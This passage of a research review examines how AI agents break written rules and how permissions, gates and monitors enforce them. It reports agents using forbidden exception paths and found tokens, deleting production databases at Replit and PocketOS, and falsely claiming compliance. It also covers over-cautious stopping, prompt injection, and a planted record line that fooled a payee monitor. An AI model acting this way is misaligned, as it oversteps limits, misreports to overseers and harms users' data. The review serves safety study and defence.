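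The owner's authority therefore counted only once the owner joined the conversation. Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. They attribute this partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a stable representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. The agents' instructions named an owner, but the model had no dependable way to check who was writing. The same paper notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology named agent identity and authorisation among the priorities of a standards initiative in February 2026.

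The same model can also respond differently to the same request. A researcher separately asked the two Claude agents to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. When the agents later discussed the requests in a shared channel, the one that had complied said it would stop granting such requests from that person.

*Agents of Chaos* doesn't report failure rates, because the researchers were looking for examples of what can go wrong. They also describe five cases in which the agents held firm or became more careful, including a refusal to help fake an email's sender. They didn't test whether a clearer written rule would have helped. An instruction never to send the owner's emails to anyone else might have stopped the first disclosure, or the agent might have treated a plausible request as an exception.

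### Custom rules in small models

*ASTRA* (Hazan, Mathov and colleagues, 2025) reports how often simulated agents kept to written rules under direct pressure. The team, at the software company Intuit, built ten agents, including a coding assistant, a travel agent and a delivery drone, with 53 rules in their system prompts. One rule limited how far a robot could extend its arm. The agents received 140 illegitimate requests. About a third were plain requests to break a rule, and the rest added pressure, such as a false claim of authority or urgency.

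The researchers tested 13 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They scored each model by the share of 140 illegitimate requests it resisted. The best three, cogito:8b, hermes3:8b and granite3.3:2b, scored 0.88 to 0.89, and the weakest, hermes3:3b, scored 0.24. Even the best model failed to resist about 15 requests.

Model size explained little of the difference. The 2-billion-parameter Granite model scored 0.88, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.54. Hazan and colleagues suggest that developers can train this ability directly, which would be consistent with the earlier results on the instruction hierarchy.

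A high score doesn't show that an agent is useful, because each scenario included only one legitimate request. A model that refused almost everything would have scored well. The score also counts failures such as calls to tools that don't exist, so it doesn't measure obedience alone.

The paper offers only weak evidence for its most surprising finding, that models resisting general attempts to obtain harmful content tended to do worse on custom rules. The correlation is −0.38, which could easily arise by chance with 13 models. It also depends entirely on three Llama models, which resisted harmful requests very well but followed custom rules poorly. Among the other ten, the correlation is about +0.65. The data do show that a developer can't assume a model will follow custom rules because it refuses to explain how to build a bomb.

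*ASTRA* also provides less evidence about long sessions than some coverage suggests. Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways* presents the results as a warning about long interactions, but quotes Hazan saying that custom attacks over several turns weren't part of this version. The agents did take several steps, planning, calling tools and reading the results. SEQUOR, in which compliance declined over 50 turns, is better evidence about long conversations. Hazan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nakash and colleagues (2025) on malicious users in long conversations, in which reminding the agent at each turn of the most relevant part of the policy worked better than repeating the whole policy.

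### Whether to trust the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues from this record that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, meaning that the system should prevent forbidden actions whatever the model proposes. This doesn't require assuming that the model is malicious. Good behaviour by the model reduces the burden on the controls, but the controls don't depend on it.

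The paper gives three main reasons. First, researchers tried for years to make image classifiers robust, but attackers repeatedly got past the defences, and they have done the same with language models without much more effort. Second, instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model that decides what it may do can misinterpret them. Third, an attacker can change the input until the model makes a different choice, even if the model always gives the same response to the same text.

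The historical argument is strong evidence against trusting any particular defence, but it can't prove that every future defence will fail, which the paper presents as a conjecture. The paper also analyses eleven real attacks on commercial agents and identifies a missing system protection in each, which shows that better controls could have stopped them. Because the analysis covers only successful attacks, it can't show how many others the models' training prevented.

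David C reaches a similar conclusion in the NCSC post, comparing the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. David C says that training the model to prioritise instructions and marking external text as data make attacks harder but don't remove the risk. The post's recommendations are to put more effort into deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, and to be wary of products advertised as stopping prompt injection. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, that system may not be a good use for a language model.

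The case for training and source marking rests on falling attack success rates. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% on the same benchmark, which is a real gain in safety for the same money and against the same attacker. But GPT-5.6 Sol was barely better than GPT-5.5, so newer models don't always improve much. Some reported progress is also hard to compare over time. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 is more robust than its predecessor, but it based that assessment partly on a new benchmark.

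Developers don't present these gains as a guarantee. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. The same article reports that Microsoft marks untrusted input for the model but also uses information-flow controls, which don't rely on the model's judgement.

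The practical disagreement is about whether a low attack success rate is enough by itself. It probably is for an agent that can only summarise public web pages. For an agent that can move money, a 2% chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts is far too high. Even a lower rate in tests wouldn't show that the agent was safe, because tests only include attacks that the testers thought of.

Treating the model as untrusted is also difficult, because someone has to write rules for what the agent may do that are precise enough for software to check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open research problem. For example, a user who asks an agent to deal with the day's emails may want it to follow an instruction in one of them.

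David C endorses a simple rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party, so there is no need to judge each instruction. An agent that reads emails from strangers would then have only the tools its owner would give a stranger. This would protect private files even if the agent obeyed every planted instruction, but the agent could no longer use those files to answer a stranger's legitimate question.

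## When the task pulls against the rule

An agent can break a rule even when no attacker, user or document argues against the rule. If the agent can finish its task only by breaking the rule, the request to finish the task may be enough to make it do so.

### Tasks that an agent can't finish within the rules

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 work scenarios built around this conflict. They are set in seven fictional organisations, including a payments company, a regional health system and a university, each with internal documents, chat messages and work tools. In every scenario, a well-meaning user assigns an everyday task and leaves. A rule protects one of the items involved, such as a payment that lacks an approval, a mailbox under a legal hold, or another team's running job. The agent can fully meet the goal only by breaking the rule. To obey it, the agent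 has to do the rest of the work, stop, and report what is missing.

Each scenario has three versions:

- **Rule in a document.** The rule is in an internal document that the task points to, and the work tools show which items it covers. For example, the finance procedure requires two signatures for a payment, and the payment tool shows that one is missing.
- **Rule from the user.** The user states the same rule in the request but has no authority to waive it.
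- **No rule.** Circumstances permit the action, so this version shows whether an agent is simply too cautious to act.

The researchers ran the two versions that contain a rule both with and without what they call persistence. With persistence, the system prompt tells the agent to keep working until the task is complete, and the user's message ends by telling it not to stop until everything is done. If the agent stops early anyway, the harness sends it a reminder to continue, up to six times. Each reminder starts with a notice that it doesn't come from the user.

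Twelve open models completed 13,968 runs. The table shows how often they broke the rule, based on a program's check of the tools' logs and the server's final state.

| Models | Document rule, no persistence | Document rule, persistence | User's rule, no persistence | User's rule, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the most violations | 61.0% | 80.2% | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| Six with the fewest | 3.4% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
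| All twelve | 32.2% | 43.6% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The overall average describes none of the models well. With persistence, gpt-oss-120b broke the document rule in 89.7% of tasks and GLM 5.3 in 1.0%. When no rule forbade the action, the six models with the fewest violations took it in 90% to 94% of runs, so their low violation rates weren't just due to a general reluctance to act.

All twelve models broke the rule more often when it was in a document. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents give more weight to rules that arrive as instructions, which fits the ranking that OpenAI's instruction hierarchy trains into models. But some of the gap may come from an extra step in the document version. The user's request states both the rule and the items it covers, whereas an agent given the document has to combine it with what it sees in a tool. Testing a document that names the protected item would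 help separate the two explanations.

Persistence raised violations in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position. Each combination of model, task and condition ran only once, so some individual changes are due to chance, but the net effect is still large. The agent broke the rule only with persistence in 439 pairs of runs and only without it in 83 pairs, a figure inferred from the totals.

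In half of the 439 pairs, the agent broke the rule before it received any reminder, so the opening instructions were enough to cause the violation. When the researchers sent only the notice, without the sentence telling the agent to continue, violations differed significantly from the runs without persistence in only one of 24 comparisons. The words about finishing seem to matter more than the extra turn. Developers often put such words in a prompt to make the agent more useful, and may not expect them to weaken a rule in a different document.

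### How the agents broke the rules

The agents had usually read the document rules they broke. With persistence, 98.3% of violations of these rules came after the text of the rule had appeared in a tool result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the transcripts of 178 violations, all from tasks where the agent had broken the rule only with persistence. In 87 of the 98 that involved a document rule, it found that the agent had written the rule down before acting.

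| Route to the violation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Used an exception path after the normal path was blocked | 52 |
| Ran the action as a test or by mistake | 37 |
| Misidentified the protected item, or included it in a bulk command | 29 |
| Filled the remaining gap in the task with the protected item | 25 |
| Sent the request again after a rejection | 14 |
| Used an exception path without trying the normal one | 11 |
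| Targeted the protected item directly | 10 |

An exception path is an emergency option in a tool, such as an override for urgent payments. The tool requires a reason but doesn't check it. The conditions for using the option appear only in the internal document, and none of the scenarios met them. So in 63 of the 178 violations, the agent used an option that the document ruled out but no technical control blocked.

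One agent, running on Gemma 4 12B, had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. It tried to sign in the name of an authorised signer, but the tool rejected this, so it stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second reminder, it noted that the documentation allowed the exception path only for payments the bank had returned, then used that path anyway to release the money. When the user had stated the rule in the request, the same model kept to it through all six reminders.

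The 66 runs in the second and third rows of the table look more like carelessness, or confusion about which item the rule protected, than decisions to break the rule. Persistence may have contributed to these violations too, because it raised the median number of tool calls from 22 to 41, which gave the agent more chances to make a mistake.

Agents often weighed the conflict in writing before they broke the rule. The judge found such a passage in 75% of the violations, but also in 61% of the runs in which an agent stopped without persisting. A reviewer who sees an agent discussing a rule therefore can't infer that it will obey.

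The content of the reasoning differed more. In 83% of the violations, the agent cited the user's goal, while 88% of the agents that stopped cited the rule or the missing approval. In a fifth of the violations, the agent wrote that it assumed the tool would block anything improper. That assumption is risky when the tool checks only some routes, because the agent then treats the unchecked routes as permitted.

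*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes similar reasoning with a scale for how far an agent goes to justify breaking a rule. A justified refusal scores 0, looking for loopholes scores 3, and the top score is for arguing that the goal is important enough to make the violation ethical. In a low-pressure example, an agent refuses when it finds it can't plan a trip without breaking a ban on air travel.

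The rates in *Unfinished-Bench* may not apply to many commercial agents, because the researchers tested no proprietary models and used only one harness. The approvers were also away throughout, and the agent had no tool for sending a colleague a request. Many real agents could ask and wait, so they could obey the rule and still finish later.

### Permission to stop

If agents break rules because they treat finishing the task as mandatory, a developer could tell them that stopping is acceptable. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction on statistical work in industry and checked whether it also made agents stop when they should have continued.

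In this kind of work, some analyses are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. An engineer who wants to know why a part's width varies must first check that the gauge measuring it is reliable. One standard requires the gauge to account for no more than 30% of the variation in the study and to distinguish at least five categories of width. If the gauge fails, the analysis is invalid, however well the agent carries it out.

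The benchmark has 97 tasks with 300 such decisions. The agent should stop or take another route in 52 of the decisions and continue in the other 248. The researchers also built 40 matched decisions. Each one puts the agent at the same point in the same workflow with different data, so that continuing is right in one case and wrong in another. An agent that always stops, or never stops, gets no matched decision fully right.

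Across 13 models, agents acted correctly in 92% of the matched cases where they should have continued, but in only 19% of those where they should have stopped. Ignorance explains only part of this gap. Agents computed the relevant check correctly in 272 of the cases that called for stopping, but still acted incorrectly in 201 of those 272.

The 19% figure counts any forbidden computation as an error, even if the agent discards the result. This is a strict standard, since human engineers sometimes run an analysis out of curiosity and leave it out of the report. Experts who reviewed a sample of written reports from 11 of the agents estimated that the agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the decisions where they should have stopped. On that sample, the experts' standard reduced the gap between how often agents correctly continued and how often they correctly stopped from 73 percentage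 points to 25.

Peng and colleagues then added a statement that a justified stop counts as completing the task and that continuing when the agent should stop earns no credit. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% in cases where it should have stopped and fell from 82% to 67% in cases where it should have continued. Most of the other models changed much less, and twelve of the thirteen still scored below 50% in cases where they should have stopped. Pressure to finish therefore can't fully explain why models fail to stop.

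For a closer look, the researchers chose the models that had changed the most and the least, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ran 960 trials on 32 paired tasks. They compared several instructions:

- **Permission to stop.** Astra went from 2.3 to 10.0 fully correct matched decisions out of 16, averaged over three attempts. A paraphrase had nearly the same effect. DeepSeek averaged fewer than two with the original wording.
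- **A stated rule.** This text set out the prerequisites and didn't mention completion. It raised DeepSeek's accuracy on decisions to stop by 25 points, to 44%, and hardly affected its other decisions. Astra lost 42 points of accuracy on work it should have continued (95% interval 14 to 65). Its 12-point gain on decisions to stop could be chance.
- **The rule with reminders.** Warnings while the agent worked raised DeepSeek's accuracy by another five points, which could also be chance.

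A clearer or stronger instruction can therefore keep an agent from doing warranted work, and the same wording can help one model and hamper another. It isn't clear why the rule hurt Astra's performance so much, but Astra may have applied the prerequisites more broadly than intended, as Codex CLI did with the idempotency rule in Dhuri's rules file.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the agent should stop and how bad each error is. Let *p* be the share of decisions that call for stopping, and suppose that wrongly continuing is *w* times as harmful as needlessly stopping. An instruction that adds *g* points of accuracy where the agent should stop, and costs *l* points where it should continue, reduces the total harm if

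*w* × *p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*

In the full benchmark, *p* is about 17%. Permission to stop lowered Astra's total from about 215 correct decisions to about 207 out of 300, because Astra had so many more chances to stop needlessly. The permission still reduces harm if a wrong continuation is at least 1.3 times as bad as a needless stop. For the stated rule, a wrong continuation would have to be about 17 times as bad, based on the gains and losses from the smaller set of tasks. Wrongly deleting a customer's records could easily be 17 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, but wrongly running a calculation that someone can throw away probably isn't.

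The outcome also depends on how the instruction presents the rule. In a small extension to genetics, three OpenAI models stopped correctly in 20 of 24 first attempts when the instructions explained what should follow from a failed check, and in 17 of 24 when the instructions gave only the numerical thresholds. The whole drop came from checks for hidden differences between the populations under study, where correct stops fell from 4 of 6 to 0 of 6. Correct stops on the other checks rose by one.

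### Replit, July 2025

Two accidents show what can happen when an agent meets an obstacle in a live system. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the app's production database, which held its live data.

According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a file called replit.md contained instructions for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a freeze on code and other actions. These instructions clearly covered the command that the agent reported running, `npm run db:push`, because it changes a database.

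No access restriction enforced the instructions. At the time, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production, so the agent needed no extra access to reach the live data. SaaStr describes a true code freeze as impossible to enforce in Replit's system.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development. He also promised a postmortem, according to NDTV.

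Other details rest on Lemkin's account, and some are unclear. SaaStr reports that he warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes during the freeze. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), his remark about eleven warnings follows a description of the agent inventing a database of 4,000 fictional people, so he may have meant a different instruction.

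The only explanation for the deletion comes from the agent. Lemkin's screenshots show that it wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty. This doesn't explain much, because either something else had already removed the data or the agent had misread a query for some unknown reason. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

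Replit responded by changing what the agent could reach. According to its documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to a development database, while the published app uses a separate one. A declared freeze is still only an instruction, but an agent that ignores it would normally damage test data rather than live data.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. In April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the volume that stored the production database. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

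1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch between credentials.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume.
3. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, without asking anyone.

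When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. The most specific was "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. That rule concerns git, a tool for managing versions of code, and its examples are a forced push and a hard reset. It doesn't literally cover what the agent did, which was to send a request to a hosting company. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, describes the rule as a ban on destructive or irreversible commands in general, but also quotes the narrower wording.

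A sensible reader would have understood that deleting a database is worse than a forced push and applied the prohibition to both, but agents don't always extend a prohibition this way. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, prohibitions had little effect on requests that used different vocabulary. Crane writes that the agent's quotation also matched PocketOS's project rules, but the post doesn't reproduce those rules, so one of them may have covered volumes.

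Crane and Railway agree that the token could delete the volume, but disagree on why. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens already existed, including some restricted to a single project. PocketOS's token had the widest scope, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make that choice obvious.

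A second control was missing. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the route the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

The loss was also smaller than it first seemed. Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume and restored a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway later recovered all the data.

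Crane's account is the main source for the first steps of the sequence, and the agent's own account is the source for its motive. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If that is true, it was mistaken about what it was deleting and did not knowingly sacrifice production data to finish a task. A clearer ban on destructive commands might have helped in either case, but a rule against touching production wouldn't have stopped an agent that thought it was working in staging.

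### Why a confession is weak evidence

The agent in the PocketOS case produced its explanation as it produces any other text, by predicting what should come next in its context. By then the context presumably included the rules, the command, its result and a question from an angry customer, which is enough to write a convincing confession. The model's internal state may also hold some trace of what led to the command, but the explanation doesn't necessarily draw on it.

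One could test this by giving the same log to a different model and asking it to explain the deletion in the first person. If its confession were just as detailed, we would learn little about the cause from the original confession beyond what was already in the log.

The wording of a question can also shape the answer. Asking an agent "Why did you break the rules?" implies that it did, and a model trained to be agreeable may not dispute this. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, but the git rule it quoted didn't clearly apply.

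Agents also sometimes claim to have followed a rule that they broke. The judge examined 178 final reports for Lee and colleagues and found that 60 made this false claim and only 67 disclosed the violation. In one of the false reports, an agent described a public status update as a draft awaiting approval, although its log showed that it had already sent the update to thousands of subscribers.

If an agent quotes a rule after acting, that shows at most that the rule was in its context, not that the agent considered the rule beforehand or that a firmer rule would have changed the outcome. Text the agent wrote before the command would be better evidence, although agents often discussed the conflict beforehand whether they then stopped or broke the rule. Crane's post includes the command and the confession, but nothing the model wrote between finding the problem and sending the request.

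To learn more about the cause, an investigator could restore the context from just before the command, remove or reword the rule, rerun the agent with each version, and count how often it deletes the volume. The token's effect is clear without this experiment, because if the token had lacked permission to delete volumes, the request would have failed whatever the agent's reason for sending it.

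## How permissions, gates and sandboxes enforce a rule

A narrower token would have protected PocketOS's database. But a permission usually allows or forbids an operation outright, while many rules depend on circumstances. For example, a company may want its agent to send email but never to send customers' data to strangers. To enforce that rule, software has to distinguish allowed emails from forbidden ones.

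### Three conditions

A 1972 report by James Anderson for the US Air Force set three conditions for a reference monitor. The monitor must check every relevant action, which is called complete mediation. The program it checks must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works.

Each condition can fail when the program is an agent. A gate on the email tool misses any mail the agent sends from a script. An agent that can edit the gate's settings file can switch the gate off. A guardrail model is far too large to verify, even if it does well in tests.

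### From the tool list to the operating system

The table lists six mechanisms in roughly the order in which they act on a call.

| Mechanism | What it decides on | What the agent gets back after a denial | A rule it can't express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool | The list of tools, before the model reads it | Nothing, since the tool isn't on offer | Email colleagues but not strangers |
| Scoping a credential | The identity and the operation it requests | An error from the service | Cancel an order only if the customer asked |
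| Checking arguments | The tool's name and arguments | A rejection message | Open an order only after identifying the customer |
| Checking the order of calls | Earlier calls and their results | A rejection message, or a new attempt at the call | Send email after reading the database, but only if the email contains none of the data |
| Tracking where data came from | Labels on files, messages and results | A rejection message, often with the reason | Don't mislead the customer |
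| Limiting files and network | The files and connections a running command opens | A failed command | Refund at most $100 through a website the agent may use |

Removing a tool is the easiest measure to verify because the whole rule is a list of tool names. However, an agent with shell access can often get the same effect another way.

A scoped credential limits every command that uses it, because the service checks each request. Both `git push` and `git -C . push` fail if the credential can't change the repository. An agent can get around this limit if it finds another credential with more access. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, and in Dhuri's test OpenCode found an administrator's token in a backup. FORGE, the policy gate in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, can keep a credential away from the agent. The agent sends a web request without the credential,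 and FORGE adds it on the server side after approving the request.

Checks on arguments work best with structured tools. A refund tool might take an order number and an amount, and a rule can compare the amount with a limit. A shell command has no such fields. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single command can run a Python script whose file and network operations are hard to predict from the command's text.

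### The gate, step by step

A gate can enforce more rules if it keeps a record of earlier calls. FORGE and similar designs process each proposed call in five steps:

1. **Intercept.** The software around the agent suspends the call before it has any effect.
2. **Look up the recorded state.** The gate collects facts about the call, the agent's authenticated identity, and the earlier events that may have influenced the call. FORGE waits until its record includes all those events. Otherwise an email could go out while the gate was still recording the database read that should have blocked it.
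3. **Evaluate the rules.** The same facts always produce the same verdict.
4. **Allow, deny or repair.** In FORGE, one applicable denial outweighs any number of permissions, and a default setting decides when no rule applies. After a denial the agent gets a message that explains the reason. Some designs have the model generate a different call instead.
5. **Log.** The gate stores the call, the facts and the verdict, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

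If the call runs, its result goes into the record for the next check. The gate rarely needs the whole history. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity of any data read so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision time was under a millisecond, so developers have little reason to let calls skip the check to save time.

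FORGE can enforce the order of steps in this way. In one case study, it blocked a coding agent's `git push` until a code analyser and a scan for leaked passwords had covered every recent edit, including the latest.

A gate can block a call that breaks a rule, but it can't force an agent to take a required step. If an agent never files an incident report, there is no call to block. A developer can often get round this by making the required step a condition for a later one, for example by having the gate block the agent from closing a ticket until the report exists. This works only if the agent tries to take the later step.

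### Permission to read and permission to send

Kaptein and colleagues illustrate the need for history with an agent that may read a database and may send email. Neither action is a problem alone, but a database read followed by an email to an outsider could be a leak. They write every rule as a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ)

that returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the next action breaks the rule. *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is the path of steps it has taken, *s* is the proposed action, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only *A* and the type of action. It returns 0 for a permitted type and 1 for any other, so it treats the email the same whether or not the agent has read the database.

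A rule that uses *P* can treat the two cases differently. Before the database read, the gate's record contains nothing sensitive, so the gate allows an email to an outsider. The read raises the recorded sensitivity to "confidential", and from then on the gate denies external emails but still allows internal ones.

The shared record Σ matters when one agent reads the database and passes a summary to a second agent, which sends it, because each agent's path looks harmless on its own. FORGE handles this case by recording messages between agents in the same graph as their tool calls.

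Kaptein and colleagues also allow scores between 0 and 1. Their rule against leaks divides the highest sensitivity so far by the maximum on the scale, so level 3 out of 5 gives 0.6. They then combine the scores of *n* rules as

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − π*ₙ*)

The result is the chance of at least one violation only if the scores are real probabilities and the violations are independent. A sensitivity of 3 out of 5 doesn't mean that 60% of such emails are leaks. If a company has two overlapping rules that each give the same email 0.6, the combined score rises to 0.84 even though the email is the same. Neither problem arises with simple yes-or-no rules, which make up most of their examples.

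They argue that only a check at run time can enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps. This is true of the exact rule, but a stricter rule that ignores history can prevent the same leak. The company could give database access to one agent and email to another, and let nothing pass between them. It could also use the military's Bell–LaPadula scheme, in which an agent may read only files at or below its clearance and write only to people whose clearance is at least as high as its own. An agent cleared for top-secret files could then never email an outsider, even to arrange lunch. The history-based rule allows that email as long as the agent hasn't read anything sensitive.

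*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tested both approaches on an agent running GPT-4.1 mini. A document contained a planted instruction to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. When the only safeguard was a prompt warning against leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. It never sent them in five trials with the history-based rule, or in five trials at each of two clearance levels with Bell–LaPadula. In every set-up, the agent still delivered a legitimate report to a colleague. The prompt's failure rate comes from one attack on an old, small model, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

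### Four classes of rule

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, sort rules into four classes according to what a monitor needs in order to check them:

- **The current call alone.** An example is a ban on transfers above a set amount.
- **Relations to earlier events.** The agent may pay only someone who already appears in the account's history.
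- **Time limits.** The agent may export data only if the customer consented within the last 24 hours.
- **The meaning of free text.** A ban on misleading advice belongs here, and this kind of monitor can't check it.

They replayed recorded benchmark runs through an existing monitoring program instead of running agents, so their figures show which runs a rule would have flagged but not how an agent would have responded to a block.

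Two runs from AgentDojo's banking tasks show why earlier events matter. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, it pays a supplier whose account number appears in those transactions. In the other, it pays an account whose number appears only in an email that an attacker planted. Limiting the amount or the tool would not distinguish the payments.

A rule that flagged any financial action caught 79.2% of successful attacks on the banking tasks, but it also flagged 11 of 25 harmless runs. Restricting the rule to transfers to unknown payees lowered these figures to 70.0% and 6 of 25. That sample of harmless runs is small, but across 700 such runs with many models, the narrower rule produced 75 fewer false alarms. It would still flag a customer's legitimate payment to someone new.

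Checking a time limit requires timestamps, and none of the three attack benchmarks in the study has them, so the researchers wrote their own logs. With a 24-hour limit, the monitor passed an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export made 48 hours after. This shows that the monitor can apply time limits, but not how often they would prevent harm.

As expected, the monitor could not reliably detect harm in free text. On R-Judge, a collection of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe, its rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases involve problems such as bad advice or misinformation, which don't show up in the pattern of calls, so a person or a second model has to check for them.

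This class has no sharp boundary, because a precise rule can depend on a fact stated in ordinary language. FORGE's airline policy denies a booking with baggage unless the customer asked for bags. The gate can apply that rule without error, but software first has to work out from the customer's messages whether they asked.

### Where the record comes from

A rule that depends on earlier events is only as reliable as the record of those events. An agent can write "the customer has confirmed" because of a mistake or a planted instruction, even when the customer has not confirmed. A gate that accepted this statement as proof would let the agent approve its own actions. The record should therefore contain what the bank's or shop's systems returned, rather than what the agent wrote.

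Even that isn't enough if the gate can't verify which system produced the text. Kekatos and colleagues showed this by attacking their own payee rule. They added one line to the text the agent had read. The line was formatted like an entry in the account's records and named the attacker as a known payee. It made the rule accept 94.0% of the 403 attacks it had previously flagged. A similar line defeated 99.0% of 203 detections by a rule about email recipients.

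They then changed the rule so that a payee counted as known only if its name came back in response to a lookup the agent had issued. The planted line was not a response to any lookup, so the attack failed every time. The stricter rule caught exactly as many attacks as before and caused no extra false alarms. The two versions behave the same on clean data, so a team that tests its gate only on ordinary tasks wouldn't discover that it had chosen the weak one. Even with the stricter rule, an attacker who controls the system that answers the lookup can still put a false payee in the record.

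*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces the order of tool calls and applies the same principle to identity checks. Before a customer-service agent can open an order, it must successfully look up the customer by email address, and the shop's database must show that the customer returned by the lookup owns the order. The agent can't meet this condition just by claiming to have verified the customer.

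Agent-C relies on the model to record the user's approval by calling `action_confirmed`, a tool its designers added. Their description mentions no check of the call against what the user wrote, so a model that misreads "let me think about it" as agreement could record an approval and pass the gate. For rules that require approval, Agent-C therefore guarantees that the agent recorded an approval before acting, but not that the user gave one.

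The problem is common because approvals usually exist only in the conversation. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything, yet none of the benchmark's 26 tools records an approval. If the user confirmed by pressing a button outside the chat, the gate could check a record that the model can't write.

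Rules fail in a different way when the record they need is missing. Kekatos and colleagues also wrote five general rules that require approval before risky actions such as deletions and payments. AgentDojo's users send one message at the start and never get a chance to approve anything, so the rules flagged every risky action. They caught 70.1% of successful attacks and flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. On the banking tasks alone, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because a banking agent's job is to move money.

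### Repairing a call

Agent-C can enforce a rule while the model is still generating a tool call. It translates the rules and the session's history into logical formulas. A solver, a program that determines whether formulas can all be true together, then checks whether the session could still end in compliance if the call went ahead. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open models, it can discard just part of the output, such as the tool's name. Commercial providers don't give it that access, so it has to query the model again from the start. After a set number of failures, the agent receives an error message with the possible reasons.

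The published algorithm never adds a discarded call to the context, so the model receives no denial until its attempts run out. Each alternative it generates must pass the same check.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. For each setting, they added 17 tasks in which a simulated customer tries to get something forbidden, such as a refund to a different payment method. The table gives the share of tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy when it had only the written version.

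| Tasks | Written policy only | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, ordinary | 93.0% | 100% |
| Airline, ordinary | 70.0% | 100% |
| Retail, forbidden requests | 23.5% | 100% |
| Airline, forbidden requests | 47.1% | 100% |

The right-hand column follows from the design, since Agent-C only lets through calls that comply with the policy as the researchers encoded it, which may differ from the written text. The task completion rates are more informative, because they show that enforcement didn't stop the agent from working. Sonnet completed 80.5% of ordinary retail tasks within the policy, up from 76.5%. On airline tasks, the rate rose from 42.0% to 43.5%, which could be chance.

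FORGE, which sends back a reason instead of regenerating the call, had a similar effect on τ²-Bench. Average success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although one model did slightly worse on airline tasks with the gate. In a separate test, agents had to register before querying a database of drug labels. They made 40 unregistered queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, because each blocked agent registered and tried again. All 15 runs with FORGE still reached the right answer.

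Agent-C and FORGE mainly differ in what they record. Agent-C keeps a single sequence of calls and results, and can also query the shop's database. FORGE keeps a graph that links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. The sequence is usually enough for a single customer-service agent. When several agents work at once, the graph can distinguish a file that influenced an email from one that another agent happened to open earlier.

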